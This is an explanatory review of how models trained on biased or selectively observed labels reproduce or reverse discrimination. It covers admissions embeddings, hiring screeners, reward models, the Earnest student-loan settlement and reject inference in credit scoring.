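One common remedy is orthogonalization, which transforms the embeddings until they are statistically independent of gender and leaves the other information in place. Isley and colleagues reject it on theoretical grounds and did not test it. Any decision that depends only on such embeddings is also independent of gender, so women's share of the places must equal their share of the applicants. This puts women at a disadvantage when they are better qualified on average. The researchers add that orthogonalization might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

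Other researchers have tried versions of it, with mixed results. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, worked with 709,000 résumés from IT firms and found that removing gender-associated directions from embeddings did not hide gender effectively. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, used 24,000 synthetic résumés whose scores were deliberately biased against women. They report that reducing the gender information inside a model kept it from reproducing the bias.

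*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used the same synthetic résumés to test adversarial training, in which one part of a network learns to predict gender while the shared part is adjusted to make that prediction fail. The method improved fairness mainly on biographies that still contained names and pronouns, and the paper recommends it as a supplement to removing those words. The dataset's designers computed its unbiased scores without reference to gender, so it is poorly suited to detecting the harm to a better-qualified group that worries Isley and colleagues.

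Redaction removes explicit gender cues before the model reads the documents, for example by replacing "he" and "she" with "they" and names with a placeholder. A model that reads only redacted documents always passes the correspondence test, because the male and female versions of an application become identical. In the admissions experiment, though, a model could still predict gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.2%. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found a similar result in their synthetic biographies, where removing explicit cues lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 97–99.5% to 75–80%. Amazon's team tried a narrow form of redaction when it neutralised particular words, and the gender information that remains after redaction may be why this gave the team little assurance.

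A redacted model can therefore have zero measured bias and still discriminate. The test compares two versions of one person, but a committee ranks different people against one another, and π still differs between real men and real women. Suppose its average were 0.65 for men's redacted applications and 0.40 for women's. At b = 2.5, the labels would then lower women's scores by 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points relative to men's. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) give the same warning about the test in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They asked a language model to rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, and removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups. Parasurama and Sedoc redacted more, removing words in order of how well they predicted gender. This hid much of the information about gender, but after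 a certain point their model got worse at screening applicants.

Marginalization keeps the cues and has the model score both the male and the female version of each application. The applicant receives a weighted average of the two scores, which also guarantees a measured bias of zero. Marginalization generally did better than redaction in the experiment, perhaps because a model given names and pronouns relies less on subtler signs of gender, which averaging would not remove.

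But marginalized models still admitted substantially fewer women, and a much less academically prepared class, than the best method. The cause was the −0.67, an advantage for women that had been standing in for real qualifications the embeddings missed. Averaging removed that advantage without accounting for the missing qualifications. In the public-service example, every applicant would get about one point for service, which is too little for women as a group and too much for men. The correction makes the model treat a man and a woman with the same file alike, but it also makes the model underrate the women.

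The researchers' own method was to build a representation that contained only what the programme considered relevant, rather than remove gender from a rich one. They and the admissions staff drew up a rubric of 396 measures: 335 of academic record, 39 of recommendation letters, 14 of essays and 8 of work history. Language models scored each application on every measure, and regressions on these "rubric embeddings" then predicted the biased scores.

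The rubric models had virtually no measured bias at any value of b. The classes they selected were the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores, and the share of women stayed stable even under heavy bias. The kitchen-sink models, with the same measures plus the ordinary embeddings, predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric models but the true scores less accurately. When a model already has the applicant's qualifications, the rest of the file mainly adds information about gender, which helps predict only the biased part of the scores. A developer who had only the biased scores, as employers usually do, would have picked the worse model.

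This comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The true scores came from officers of the programme whose staff helped write the rubric, and those officers judged applicants almost entirely on what the rubric covers. The rubric classes also did better on other measures of quality, including earlier grades, but the rubric includes grades too. The experiment did not track how well students did on the course.

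A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the approach extends beyond admissions. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and learn what to reward from judgements about which answer is better. The language model had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one mostly female and one mostly male. The bias was again artificial, because the researchers altered a growing share of the judgements to favour the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the language models they trained, and it spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Reward models that could use only rubric scores passed on little of it. One rubric item measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but not which sex benefited,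 so these reward models had no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypes.

Rubrics take experts a lot of time to write, and a model that uses them can still learn bias, because biased scores can distort the weights it gives to legitimate criteria. If women do more public service and selectors mark women down, the model will learn to give public service too little weight, which will lower women's scores without any reference to gender. A correspondence test would not detect this, because changing "she" to "he" leaves the public service on the résumé.

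## Hiring models trained on decisions or on performance

What a hiring model is trained to predict can determine which group it favours. An employer can train a model to predict whom its managers hired, or how well those people went on to perform. If the managers discriminated against a group, a model trained on their decisions will score that group lower. A model trained on performance may favour the group instead, because the managers hired only its strongest members. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this effect *bias reversal* and prove that it occurs under three conditions. Reuters did not report what Amazon trained its résumé models to predict.

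### The same records, opposite scores

Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in two groups of applicants, A and B. A manager judges ability accurately at interview but records only each applicant's group. The manager hires people from A whose ability is above 50 and people from B whose ability is above 70. Performance in the job equals ability. The firm can train a model on these records in several ways:

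| Label | Training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired or not | All applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Performance | People hired | 75 | 85 |
| Performance, counting people not hired as zero | All applicants | 37.5 | 25.5 |

The true average ability is 50 in both groups. The model trained on decisions favours A, as the manager did. The model trained on performance favours B, because the people hired from B have abilities between 70 and 100 and average 85. Filling in the missing outcomes with zeros makes this model favour A again, because it treats everyone the manager rejected as a failure.

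A more prejudiced manager would push the first two models further apart. With a bar of 80 for group B, the model of decisions would give B 20% and the model of performance would give it 90. To see why, write μ for the average performance of people with recorded features x in group B, and u for how much an applicant's unrecorded qualities raise or lower the manager's estimate. The manager's ordinary bar is c, and the extra demand on group B is τ. A model of performance then learns

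$$E[Y \mid x, B, \text{hired}] = \mu + E[\,u \mid u \ge c + \tau - \mu\,]$$

Raising τ removes the people with the lowest u, so the last term cannot fall. In the example, μ and c are both 50 and τ is 20. The manager hires people whose u is between 20 and 50. Their average u is 35, which gives the score of 85.

B's score is more favourable than A's but less accurate, overestimating the average applicant by 35 points compared with 25 for A. The effect also works against groups that managers favour. If the manager had hired applicants from B above 30, those hired would have averaged 65 and the model would have given A the higher score.

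Rambachan and Roth illustrated their result with police searches in New York. Officers prejudiced against a group search its members on weaker suspicion, so more of those searches find nothing, and a model trained on the results predicts a lower risk for that group. Rambachan and Roth took records of more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013 and simulated increasing bias by discarding some of them, using a different risk threshold for each race. They left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the final models. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained on who was searched, or on a label that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there.

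### When the conditions fail

Bias reversal requires selective labels. If the firm had given every applicant a trial, the model would score both groups at 50.

The manager must also discriminate by preference, which in this model means setting a higher bar for one group. With a bar of 50 for everyone, both groups would score 75. A manager who wrongly believes that people in B are 20 points weaker than they seem will hire the same people as one who sets a higher bar out of dislike. But discrimination can take other forms. If the manager barely reads applications from B and hires 30% of that group's applicants at random, those employees will average 50, compared with 75 for A, so both the model of decisions and the model of performance will favour A.

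Finally, the manager must have used an unrecorded input that helps to predict performance. If the file contained a test that measured ability exactly, an employee who scored 80 would perform at 80 in either group, so the model would not give members of B a bonus.

Leaving out the group field does not necessarily prevent the reversal. If other features reveal who belongs to B, the model gives the bonus to those features, just as it attached a penalty to the savings account in the loan example. If the features reveal group membership imperfectly, the gap between the groups can move either way. Suppose the people in B excluded by a higher bar have records like those of people in A. Their absence from the training data raises the predicted performance of everyone with similar records, most of whom are in A.

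### Biased performance ratings

Rambachan and Roth assume that the firm measures performance without bias, but many employers have only managers' ratings. If the manager in the example also underrates every employee from B by 20 points, their average rating falls from 85 to 65. The model trained on performance now favours A, whose employees still average 75.

Underrating B's employees by 10 points in appraisals would be enough to cancel the reversal. Each point added to B's hiring bar raises its employees' average ability by half a point, while each point of underrating lowers their recorded average by a full point. If a manager applies the same penalty at the interview and in appraisals, a model trained on those appraisals will therefore disfavour B.

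*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes a related error with yes-or-no labels, in which the labelling process records some of a group's successes as failures but never the reverse. If half the people in group B are good workers and 40% of those workers are labelled bad, the records will show only 30% of the group as good.

### Which model earns more

Even with accurate ratings, bias reversal can be expensive. Suppose a hire is worth their ability minus 60 to the firm, so hiring at random loses money. The model of performance predicts 85 for every applicant from B, so the firm hires them all. Their real average is 50, so the firm loses an average of 10 per hire. If the firm used a model of decisions with a cut-off of 50%, it would reject them all and lose nothing.

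*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) develops this argument in a more general model in which applicants are either qualified or unqualified. If the past decision-maker was prejudiced beyond a certain level, a firm earns more from applicants in the disadvantaged group by copying the past decisions than by predicting qualification. Below that level, predicting qualification earns more. The result requires that hiring everyone would lose money and that applicants' qualities are distributed in certain ways.

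If the past manager in the ability example had favoured B and hired everyone in it, the firm would know the group's true average of 50, and a model trained on performance would correctly predict a loss from hiring B at random. A model trained on decisions would score B at 100%, and following it would lose the firm 10 per hire.

An impartial firm could therefore have a financial reason to keep a model that passes on discrimination. At the extreme, though, the copying model's advantage comes from hiring nobody in the group, which earns exactly zero. Jin also compares two naive uses of the data, in which the firm treats either score as the probability that an applicant is qualified, although one score describes only people hired by a selective manager and the other describes the manager's choices. A firm that corrected for selection or collected better data might do better than with either model.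 Jin finds that the model of qualification becomes less profitable as past prejudice increases, so a firm using that model benefits from records in which more of the disadvantaged group were hired.

### A résumé screener trained on past offers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The label was one if the applicant had received a job offer and zero otherwise, even if recruiters had never interviewed them. Assigning zeros to people who were never interviewed makes the label less favourable to a group as past recruiters' prejudice against that group increases.

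The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 who had at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview, and recruiters screened the rest as usual. Neither the applicants nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

On their own, recruiters interviewed about half of the flagged applicants. The interview guarantee added 30%, whom recruiters would have rejected, and the remaining 20% or so withdrew. Because the guarantee was assigned at random, comparing applicants who had it with those who didn't shows how people selected only by the algorithm performed at interview. They passed 37% of the time and were 14% more likely to receive an offer than applicants selected by both the algorithm and the recruiters.

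They also accepted 87% of their offers. The improvement in acceptance is given as 18% in the draft's abstract and about 15% in its results. Those who were hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted per day. This measure is crude, although colleagues reviewed the code and the company did not reward employees for its length.

The gains came largely from applicants recruiters tended to overlook, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without referrals or experience. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. It could help these applicants even if it deducted points for their characteristics. If recruiters subtract ten points for inexperience and an algorithm subtracts four, inexperienced applicants are better off with the algorithm.

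The experiment is good evidence that the company was missing strong applicants. It is weaker evidence for replacing the recruiters, because the random guarantee did not test what would happen to applicants whom recruiters liked but the algorithm would have rejected. The algorithm was also trained on interview results, which were one of the main measures of its success, so the pass rate could not reveal a prejudice that the interviewers shared.

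### Why inconsistent recruiters help

Cowgill explains how an algorithm trained on biased records could improve on the people who produced them. The recruiters' inconsistency can act like an accidental experiment by giving some people from a disfavoured group the chance to show how well they do.

Suppose recruiters see 1,000 pairs of applicants and may interview one person from each pair. Each pair has one applicant from a famous university and one from an obscure university. Applicants from the obscure university would pass 40% of interviews, and those from the famous university would pass 20%. The recruiters prefer the famous university, but they sometimes choose the other applicant because of mood, fatigue or differences between recruiters.

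| Pairs in which recruiters choose the obscure university | Offers to its applicants | Offers to applicants from the famous university | University the algorithm chooses | Offers if the algorithm chooses every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 160 | 120 | Obscure | 400 |
| 250 | 100 | 150 | Famous | 200 |

In the first case, applicants from the obscure university receive more offers despite having fewer interviews. The algorithm learns to prefer them, and the company makes 400 offers per 1,000 interviews instead of 280. In the second case, recruiters interview so few of them that they receive fewer offers despite their higher pass rate. The algorithm learns to always choose applicants from the famous university, and offers fall from 250 to 200 because it removes the inconsistency that had let some of the better applicants through.

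The larger the difference in quality, the less inconsistency the algorithm needs. If applicants from the obscure university passed 80% of their interviews, choosing them in 250 pairs would be enough, because they would receive 200 offers, compared with 150 for the others.

The recruiters' inconsistency helps because the offer label includes the interview result. A model trained only on who got an interview would choose the candidate from the famous university in both cases, because the recruiters usually did. Models of judges remove random error but keep any prejudice the judges share, whereas an algorithm trained on the offer label can learn from some of the cases where recruiters departed from their usual preference.

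This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's theorem, which concerns what happens as prejudice increases, not whether a model will be more or less prejudiced than the recruiters it learned from. When the recruiters choose the obscure university in 250 pairs instead of 400, its applicants' average label falls from 16% to 10%, as the theorem predicts. Even in the favourable case, the algorithm underestimates the obscure university. Its applicants receive 1.33 times as many offers as the others, although they are twice as likely to pass an interview.

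*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) warns that experts may provide worse training labels than less consistent people. Accuracy scores can hide this because a model fits inconsistent recruiters' records less well, even though those records may contain the information needed to improve on their decisions.

This explanation holds only if the inconsistency is unrelated to the applicants' quality. If recruiters chose people from the obscure university only when they noticed something promising that was not in the file, those people would pass more often than others from the same university. The algorithm would then overestimate the group, as in bias reversal.

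Cowgill states that the strongest gains in the experiment came from applicants whom recruiters were unlikely to choose but had judged inconsistently. However, the March 2020 draft leaves its results section on noise blank, so the evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than the evidence that the algorithm found good applicants. Accidental variation is also an unreliable source of data for later models, because once a company automates its screening, the algorithm's consistency may remove the variation that made the algorithm useful.

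### Trying unfamiliar applicants on purpose

A company can deliberately create useful variation by interviewing some people whose prospects are uncertain. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then compared the models' interview choices with those of the company's recruiters for January 2018 to April 2019.

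Their conventional model predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They trained it only on people whom recruiters had interviewed, since counting everyone else as a failure would have confused the recruiters' decisions with the applicants' quality. The exploring model began with the same prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{E}[Y \mid x] + 1.96\,B(x)$$

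$$B(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}$$

Here x̄ is the average of the applicants' features, and V measures how much those features vary in the training data. The bonus is larger for people with unusual features, especially where the training data contain little variation. If two applicants have the same predicted chance of being hired, this model ranks higher the one it has less data on. Computer scientists call this an *upper confidence bound* method, because it ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their prospects. The bonuses shrink as the models gather results.

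Each method selected the same number of people:

| Method | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Compared with recruiters, the conventional model more than halved their share of interviews, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but both were much higher than the recruiters' rate.

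The models' hiring rates are estimates, because hiring outcomes are known only for applicants whom recruiters interviewed (a selective labels problem). Li and colleagues estimated the rates from interviewed applicants similar to those the models would choose, giving more weight to kinds of applicants the models would choose more often than recruiters did. This works only if recruiters did not use unrecorded information about applicants' quality when deciding whom to interview.

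That assumption could be checked because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been detecting quality that the data did not show, the few applicants strict recruiters approved should have done better at interview than the many approved by lenient ones, but they did not. Recruiters also worked from a standardised online form and never met the applicants, so they had little chance to learn anything missing from the data.

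A higher bar for Black and Hispanic applicants would produce bias reversal, with the model favouring them, only if recruiters had selected on useful unrecorded information. Recruiters apparently had not, which may help explain why the conventional model did not favour these applicants. The label could also contain bias, because being hired depended on the judgement of interviewers and managers as well as on the applicant accepting an offer. Li and colleagues therefore interpret their results as improvements by the company's own standards.

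They also trained a model to predict the recruiters' decisions. Among applicants who had been interviewed, they compared the top half ranked by this recruiter model with the top half ranked by the conventional model. The company had hired 7.5% of the applicants who were only in the recruiter model's top half and 16.7% of those who were only in the conventional model's. Job performance data were scarce, but among 180 employees with ratings, those with high scores from the recruiter model were less likely to receive a top rating.

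The exploring model's effect on diversity depended partly on its access to applicants' race, ethnicity and gender. When the researchers removed those fields, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were common in the pool, which had lowered their bonuses when the model used race. Without that field, the model rated them as more unusual because their education and work histories were less common.

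When the researchers required the conventional model's selections to match the racial and ethnic composition of the applicant pool in each batch of 100 applications, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The quota forced the model to choose a similar number of applicants from a given group in every batch, whether or not the batch contained strong candidates from that group, whereas the exploring model could choose several in one batch and none in another.

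Li and colleagues found no evidence that either model learned much during the 16 months, so the increase in diversity did not come from discovering that the company had underestimated Black and Hispanic applicants. They therefore ran simulations in which the chance that a Black applicant would be hired after an interview rose during 2018 until it reached 100%. The exploring model soon detected the change because it was already selecting more Black applicants for interviews, while the conventional model took longer. In simulations where a minority group's prospects worsened, the exploring model selected far fewer applicants from that group.

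The real data limited learning because the models could update only on people whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn from only those five results. That would slow its learning even if the five were typical. If recruiters had picked the best five, the model would also overestimate the other 45. The check on strict and lenient recruiters makes this bias less likely, but only a live trial could provide the missing 45 results.

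## Loan models that copy approvals or see only approved borrowers

Lenders, like employers, can train a model on their own past decisions or on how the people they accepted later performed. Massachusetts has accused Earnest Operations, a US student lender, of building a model to replicate its earlier decisions. Most credit scores instead predict repayment. Their developers train them on approved loans, so the developers never find out how refused applicants would have repaid.

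### Earnest Operations

In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denied them, and because the case settled without a trial, no court has tested them.

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and making new ones in 2019. According to the Attorney General, its original refinancing model was a scorecard, and staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a college's borrowers default. An applicant could therefore lose points because other borrowers from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged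 that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

Underwriters could also overrule the model. Written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but the Attorney General alleged that in practice underwriters had discretion over approvals and prices until 2018. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no practice for recording how underwriters made these exceptions.

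Some of the reasons that Earnest did record were allegedly wrong. Employees who refused an applicant chose a reason from a drop-down list, which sometimes omitted educational variables that the models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. The recorded reasons would therefore have misled an analyst who later used them to reconstruct the logging policy.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). It applied this rule before they submitted a full application, without considering whether they could repay.

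The most relevant allegation, made in one sentence of the document, is that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate the refinancing decisions. The document does not specify the training data, the years they covered or how closely the new model matched the old decisions.

Decisions made before September 2017 would reflect the penalty based on a college's default rate, and a model fitted to them could relearn it from school rank or degree type, which the document lists among the inputs to Earnest's models. Decisions made before 2018 would also reflect the underwriters' discretion. A model carried over from refinancing to new loans would also be scoring different applicants. People refinancing a loan have often finished college and started work, while many people seeking a new loan have no career to assess. The applicant's college is one of the few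 things both files would contain, so the model might depend on it heavily.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the college default rate or school rank as inputs and requires it to drop the green-card rule. Earnest's models also may not replicate that rule, which they could do by inferring immigration status from proxies. The settlement has no equivalent clause covering proxies for the college default rate, although Earnest must test its models every year for compliance with fair-lending law. It must also store each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, the decision, the price and any later defaults. An auditor could use these records to see where staff had departed from the model.

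### How much of a biased approval record a model learns

Earnest's data are not public, but an experiment on mortgage applications suggests how much bias a model can learn from approvals. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) used records of about 2.07 million applications made in 2018. Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a US bank regulator), switched randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until that group's denial rate rose from 9.5% to about 19%. Tenev then trained a model on the altered decisions using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The model's inputs included credit score, income, debts, property value and county, but not ethnicity.

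| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Other applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model trained on the biased decisions | 17.3% | 6.4% |

The model reproduced most of the gap by learning that people with certain features were denied more often and lowering all their scores. Those with the weakest files then fell below the cut-off, whether or not the simulated bias had hit them. No model could have predicted which Hispanic and Latino applicants would receive the added denials, since these were random within the group. Among these applicants, the model's AUROC was only 0.626 when Tenev compared its scores with the altered decisions, but 0.765 against the original decisions, which the model had never seen.

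The bias that Tenev added was much larger than recent estimates of unequal treatment in American mortgage decisions. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in denials. Gaps of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of those. A model trained on such decisions would have far less unequal treatment to copy than Tenev's had, but it would still pass on any disadvantage reflected in applicants' credit scores or debts.

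### Scores trained on repayment

A score trained on repayment has selective labels, because a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves. At some lenders, these are a small minority. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines LendingClub, an American online lender that refused 337,277 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans that have since been repaid or defaulted. Whether the applicant would repay is known for about 14% of these applicants.

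Even the features can reflect the lender's decisions. LendingClub's file gives the requested amount for refused applications, but it may give a smaller amount for issued loans, because the credit department sometimes reduced the sum. If staff cut a worrying request from $20,000 to $12,000, the data would show an ordinary application for $12,000.

The industry has long known about the problem. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013), a set of slides for the credit-reporting company Experian, describes training on approved loans alone as easy and quick, but "Biased by previous strategies and decisions".

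If a lender decides using only recorded features, its approved borrowers are a fair guide to how refused applicants with the same features would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that this no longer holds when staff override a scorecard using unrecorded information, such as a court judgment for an unpaid debt.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files, but loan officers learn that 500 of them have court judgments. Of those 500, 40% would default, as would 10% of the others. The officers refuse everyone with a judgment. The bank's records then show a default rate of 10%, but it would have been 25% if all 1,000 had received loans. A model trained on these records without the court judgments will predict 10% for the next 1,000 applicants with the same file. This prediction is too optimistic for the same reason that bias reversal occurs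 in hiring.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Write a(x) for the share of applicants with features x whom the lender approved, and d(x) for the default rate among those it approved. The share whom the new data label as good is then

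$$P(\text{labelled good} \mid x) = a(x)\,[1 - d(x)]$$

The factor a(x) is the old approval rule. If borrowers in two districts default equally often, at 10%, but the lender approved 80% of applicants in one and 20% in the other, the data will label 72% of the first district's applicants good and 18% of the second's. That gap comes from the approvals, even though the label appears to record repayment. Hospital data can contain the same error. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes datasets in which researchers counted untested patients as healthy, so a group that doctors tested less often appeared healthier.

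More careful versions begin with a model trained on approved borrowers. Analysts use it to score the refused applicants, turn those scores into labels, and train a new model on everyone. In the court-judgment example, the first model gives the 500 refused people a default risk of 10%. The new training data then contain 1,000 people with an apparent default rate of 10%, so the estimate is as wrong as before but seems to be supported by twice as many records.

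Another method, *parcelling*, lets analysts assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores. If the analysts multiply the refused group's risk by four, they get 40%, which is correct. But if the officers had refused those 500 people because of where they lived, and only 10% of them would have defaulted, the bank's records would look exactly the same. Multiplying by four would then add 150 defaults that would never have happened, and make the officers' prejudice look like evidence about repayment. The new model would learn to penalise any recorded feature that was more common in the refused district.

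Reject inference can carry the old rule forward even when its errors are equally large for every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, derive a formula for this. Let Δ be the true difference between two groups' repayment rates and Δ̃ the difference after analysts have filled in the missing labels. Then

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + (r_1\varepsilon_1 - r_0\varepsilon_0)$$

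where r is the share of a group that the lender refused and ε is the average error in predicted repayment among those refused. Suppose the predictions are ten percentage points too pessimistic for refused people in both groups. If the lender refused 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the estimates will be six points too low for group 1 and two points too low for group 0. A gap of four points appears between groups that may be equally reliable, because the lender refused one of them more often.

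Comparing approved borrowers does not solve this. Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that approved borrowers from two groups can repay equally well even when all applicants from those groups would not. A lender could produce this result by choosing whom to approve from each group.

A new model's agreement with old refusals also does not prove that they were justified. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scoring model for small businesses in Malaysia, trained on approved applicants. The model rated 256 of 264 refused applicants as high risk and none as low risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals were based on genuine signs of credit risk. The result partly supports this, because the refused applicants had features associated with risk among approved ones. But there was no repayment data for the refused applicants, and a model's predictions are least reliable for applicants unlike those it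 was trained on.

Statisticians may be able to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones without lending to refused applicants if they have a *shadow variable*. This is a recorded fact that predicts repayment but had no influence on the decision once repayment and the other recorded features are taken into account. Bücker (2026) explains in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that such variables are hard to find because lenders also try to predict repayment. They normally use any fact they know to be useful, which disqualifies it. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

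Credit researchers still disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate improvements. To find out whether it helps, a lender has to lend to people it would normally refuse.

### Loans approved at random

Kozodoi and colleagues had data from such a trial. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would ordinarily have refused. The researchers also had records of 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted normally and 18,047 that it had rejected. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Of the normally accepted loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the random ones.

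These figures allow a rough estimate for refused applicants. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applications. If the random sample represents all applicants, 73 to 84% of those Monedo refused would have gone bad, so the old scores contained a lot of information about risk. But the other 16 to 27% would have repaid, and a lender that labelled all refused applicants as bad would train its next model as if they had defaulted.

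The researchers trained models using several ways of handling refused applicants, then tested each model on the random loans. The last column below shows the share of bad loans if a lender approved only the applicants with the best scores, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
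| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did far more harm than leaving them out, and most of the other methods made little difference. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method adds only some of the refused applicants to the training data. It excludes those who are very unlike accepted borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, because they add little information. A simple model then labels the applicants it can classify most confidently, and a more flexible model learns from the enlarged dataset. This lowered the share of bad loans by 1.8 percentage points compared with leaving refused applicants out, but the researchers describe the potential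 of reject inference as modest.

They found a bigger benefit in correcting how lenders test their models. When they tested models on accepted borrowers, the estimated AUROC typically differed by about 0.12 from its value on the random loans. Their alternative adds refused applicants to the test set, repeatedly assigns them random labels based on default probabilities from an earlier scorecard, and averages the results. This reduced the typical error to about 0.01. The old scorecard influences the test of its replacement, which could be a problem if the old scorecard was badly wrong about a group. In simulations, though, even heavily distorted probabilities gave better estimates than testing on accepted borrowers alone.

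The random loans make this better evidence than most studies of reject inference, which test their methods only on people a lender had accepted. But it comes from one lender with an unusually high default rate, and three of the researchers worked for Monedo at the time. Monedo's approvals were also fully automated, so staff had little opportunity to act on information that wasn't recorded. The best method may differ where underwriters often overrule a model, as Earnest's allegedly could. In simulations where staff used a hidden feature to replace more than a fifth of the scorecard's choices, the researchers' method did worse than a Heckman model, which estimates acceptance and repayment together.

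Random approvals are rare because they are expensive. As *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, the lender must lend to high-risk people it would normally turn away, and at Monedo about two thirds of the random loans went bad. A lender can limit the cost by keeping such loans few and small, or by randomising only among doubtful applicants near the cut-off, though it then learns nothing new about applicants far below it.

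### How each model chooses the next model's data

Lenders retrain their scoring models as new repayments arrive, but the current model determines who gets a loan, and therefore whose repayments the next model can learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with only one feature in which this goes badly wrong.

Applicants have either x = −1 (90% of them) or x = 1 (10%). All of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable weight, θ, which can be anything from zero to a fixed maximum B, and it predicts repayment with probability

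$$\sigma(\theta x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta x}}$$

The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. If it could see what everyone would do, it would choose the weight that minimised the average prediction error, measured by the usual logarithmic loss:

$$0.9\,\ln(1 + e^{\theta}) + 0.1\,\ln(1 + e^{-\theta})$$

This is smallest at θ = 0. Everyone then has a predicted probability of exactly 50%, and the lender approves them all.

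Now suppose it starts with θ = 0.1. The predicted probability of repayment is 47.5% for people with x = −1 and 52.5% for people with x = 1, and this small difference leads the lender to refuse nine tenths of its applicants. All its new repayment data come from people with x = 1, and the loss on those data is just ln(1 + e^(−θ)). This loss falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, B. If B is 5, the new model predicts repayment with a probability of 99.3% for people with x = 1 and 0.7% for people with x = −1, although nobody has defaulted. Further retraining changes nothing. The model looks excellent on the data the lender can see, because everyone it approves repays.

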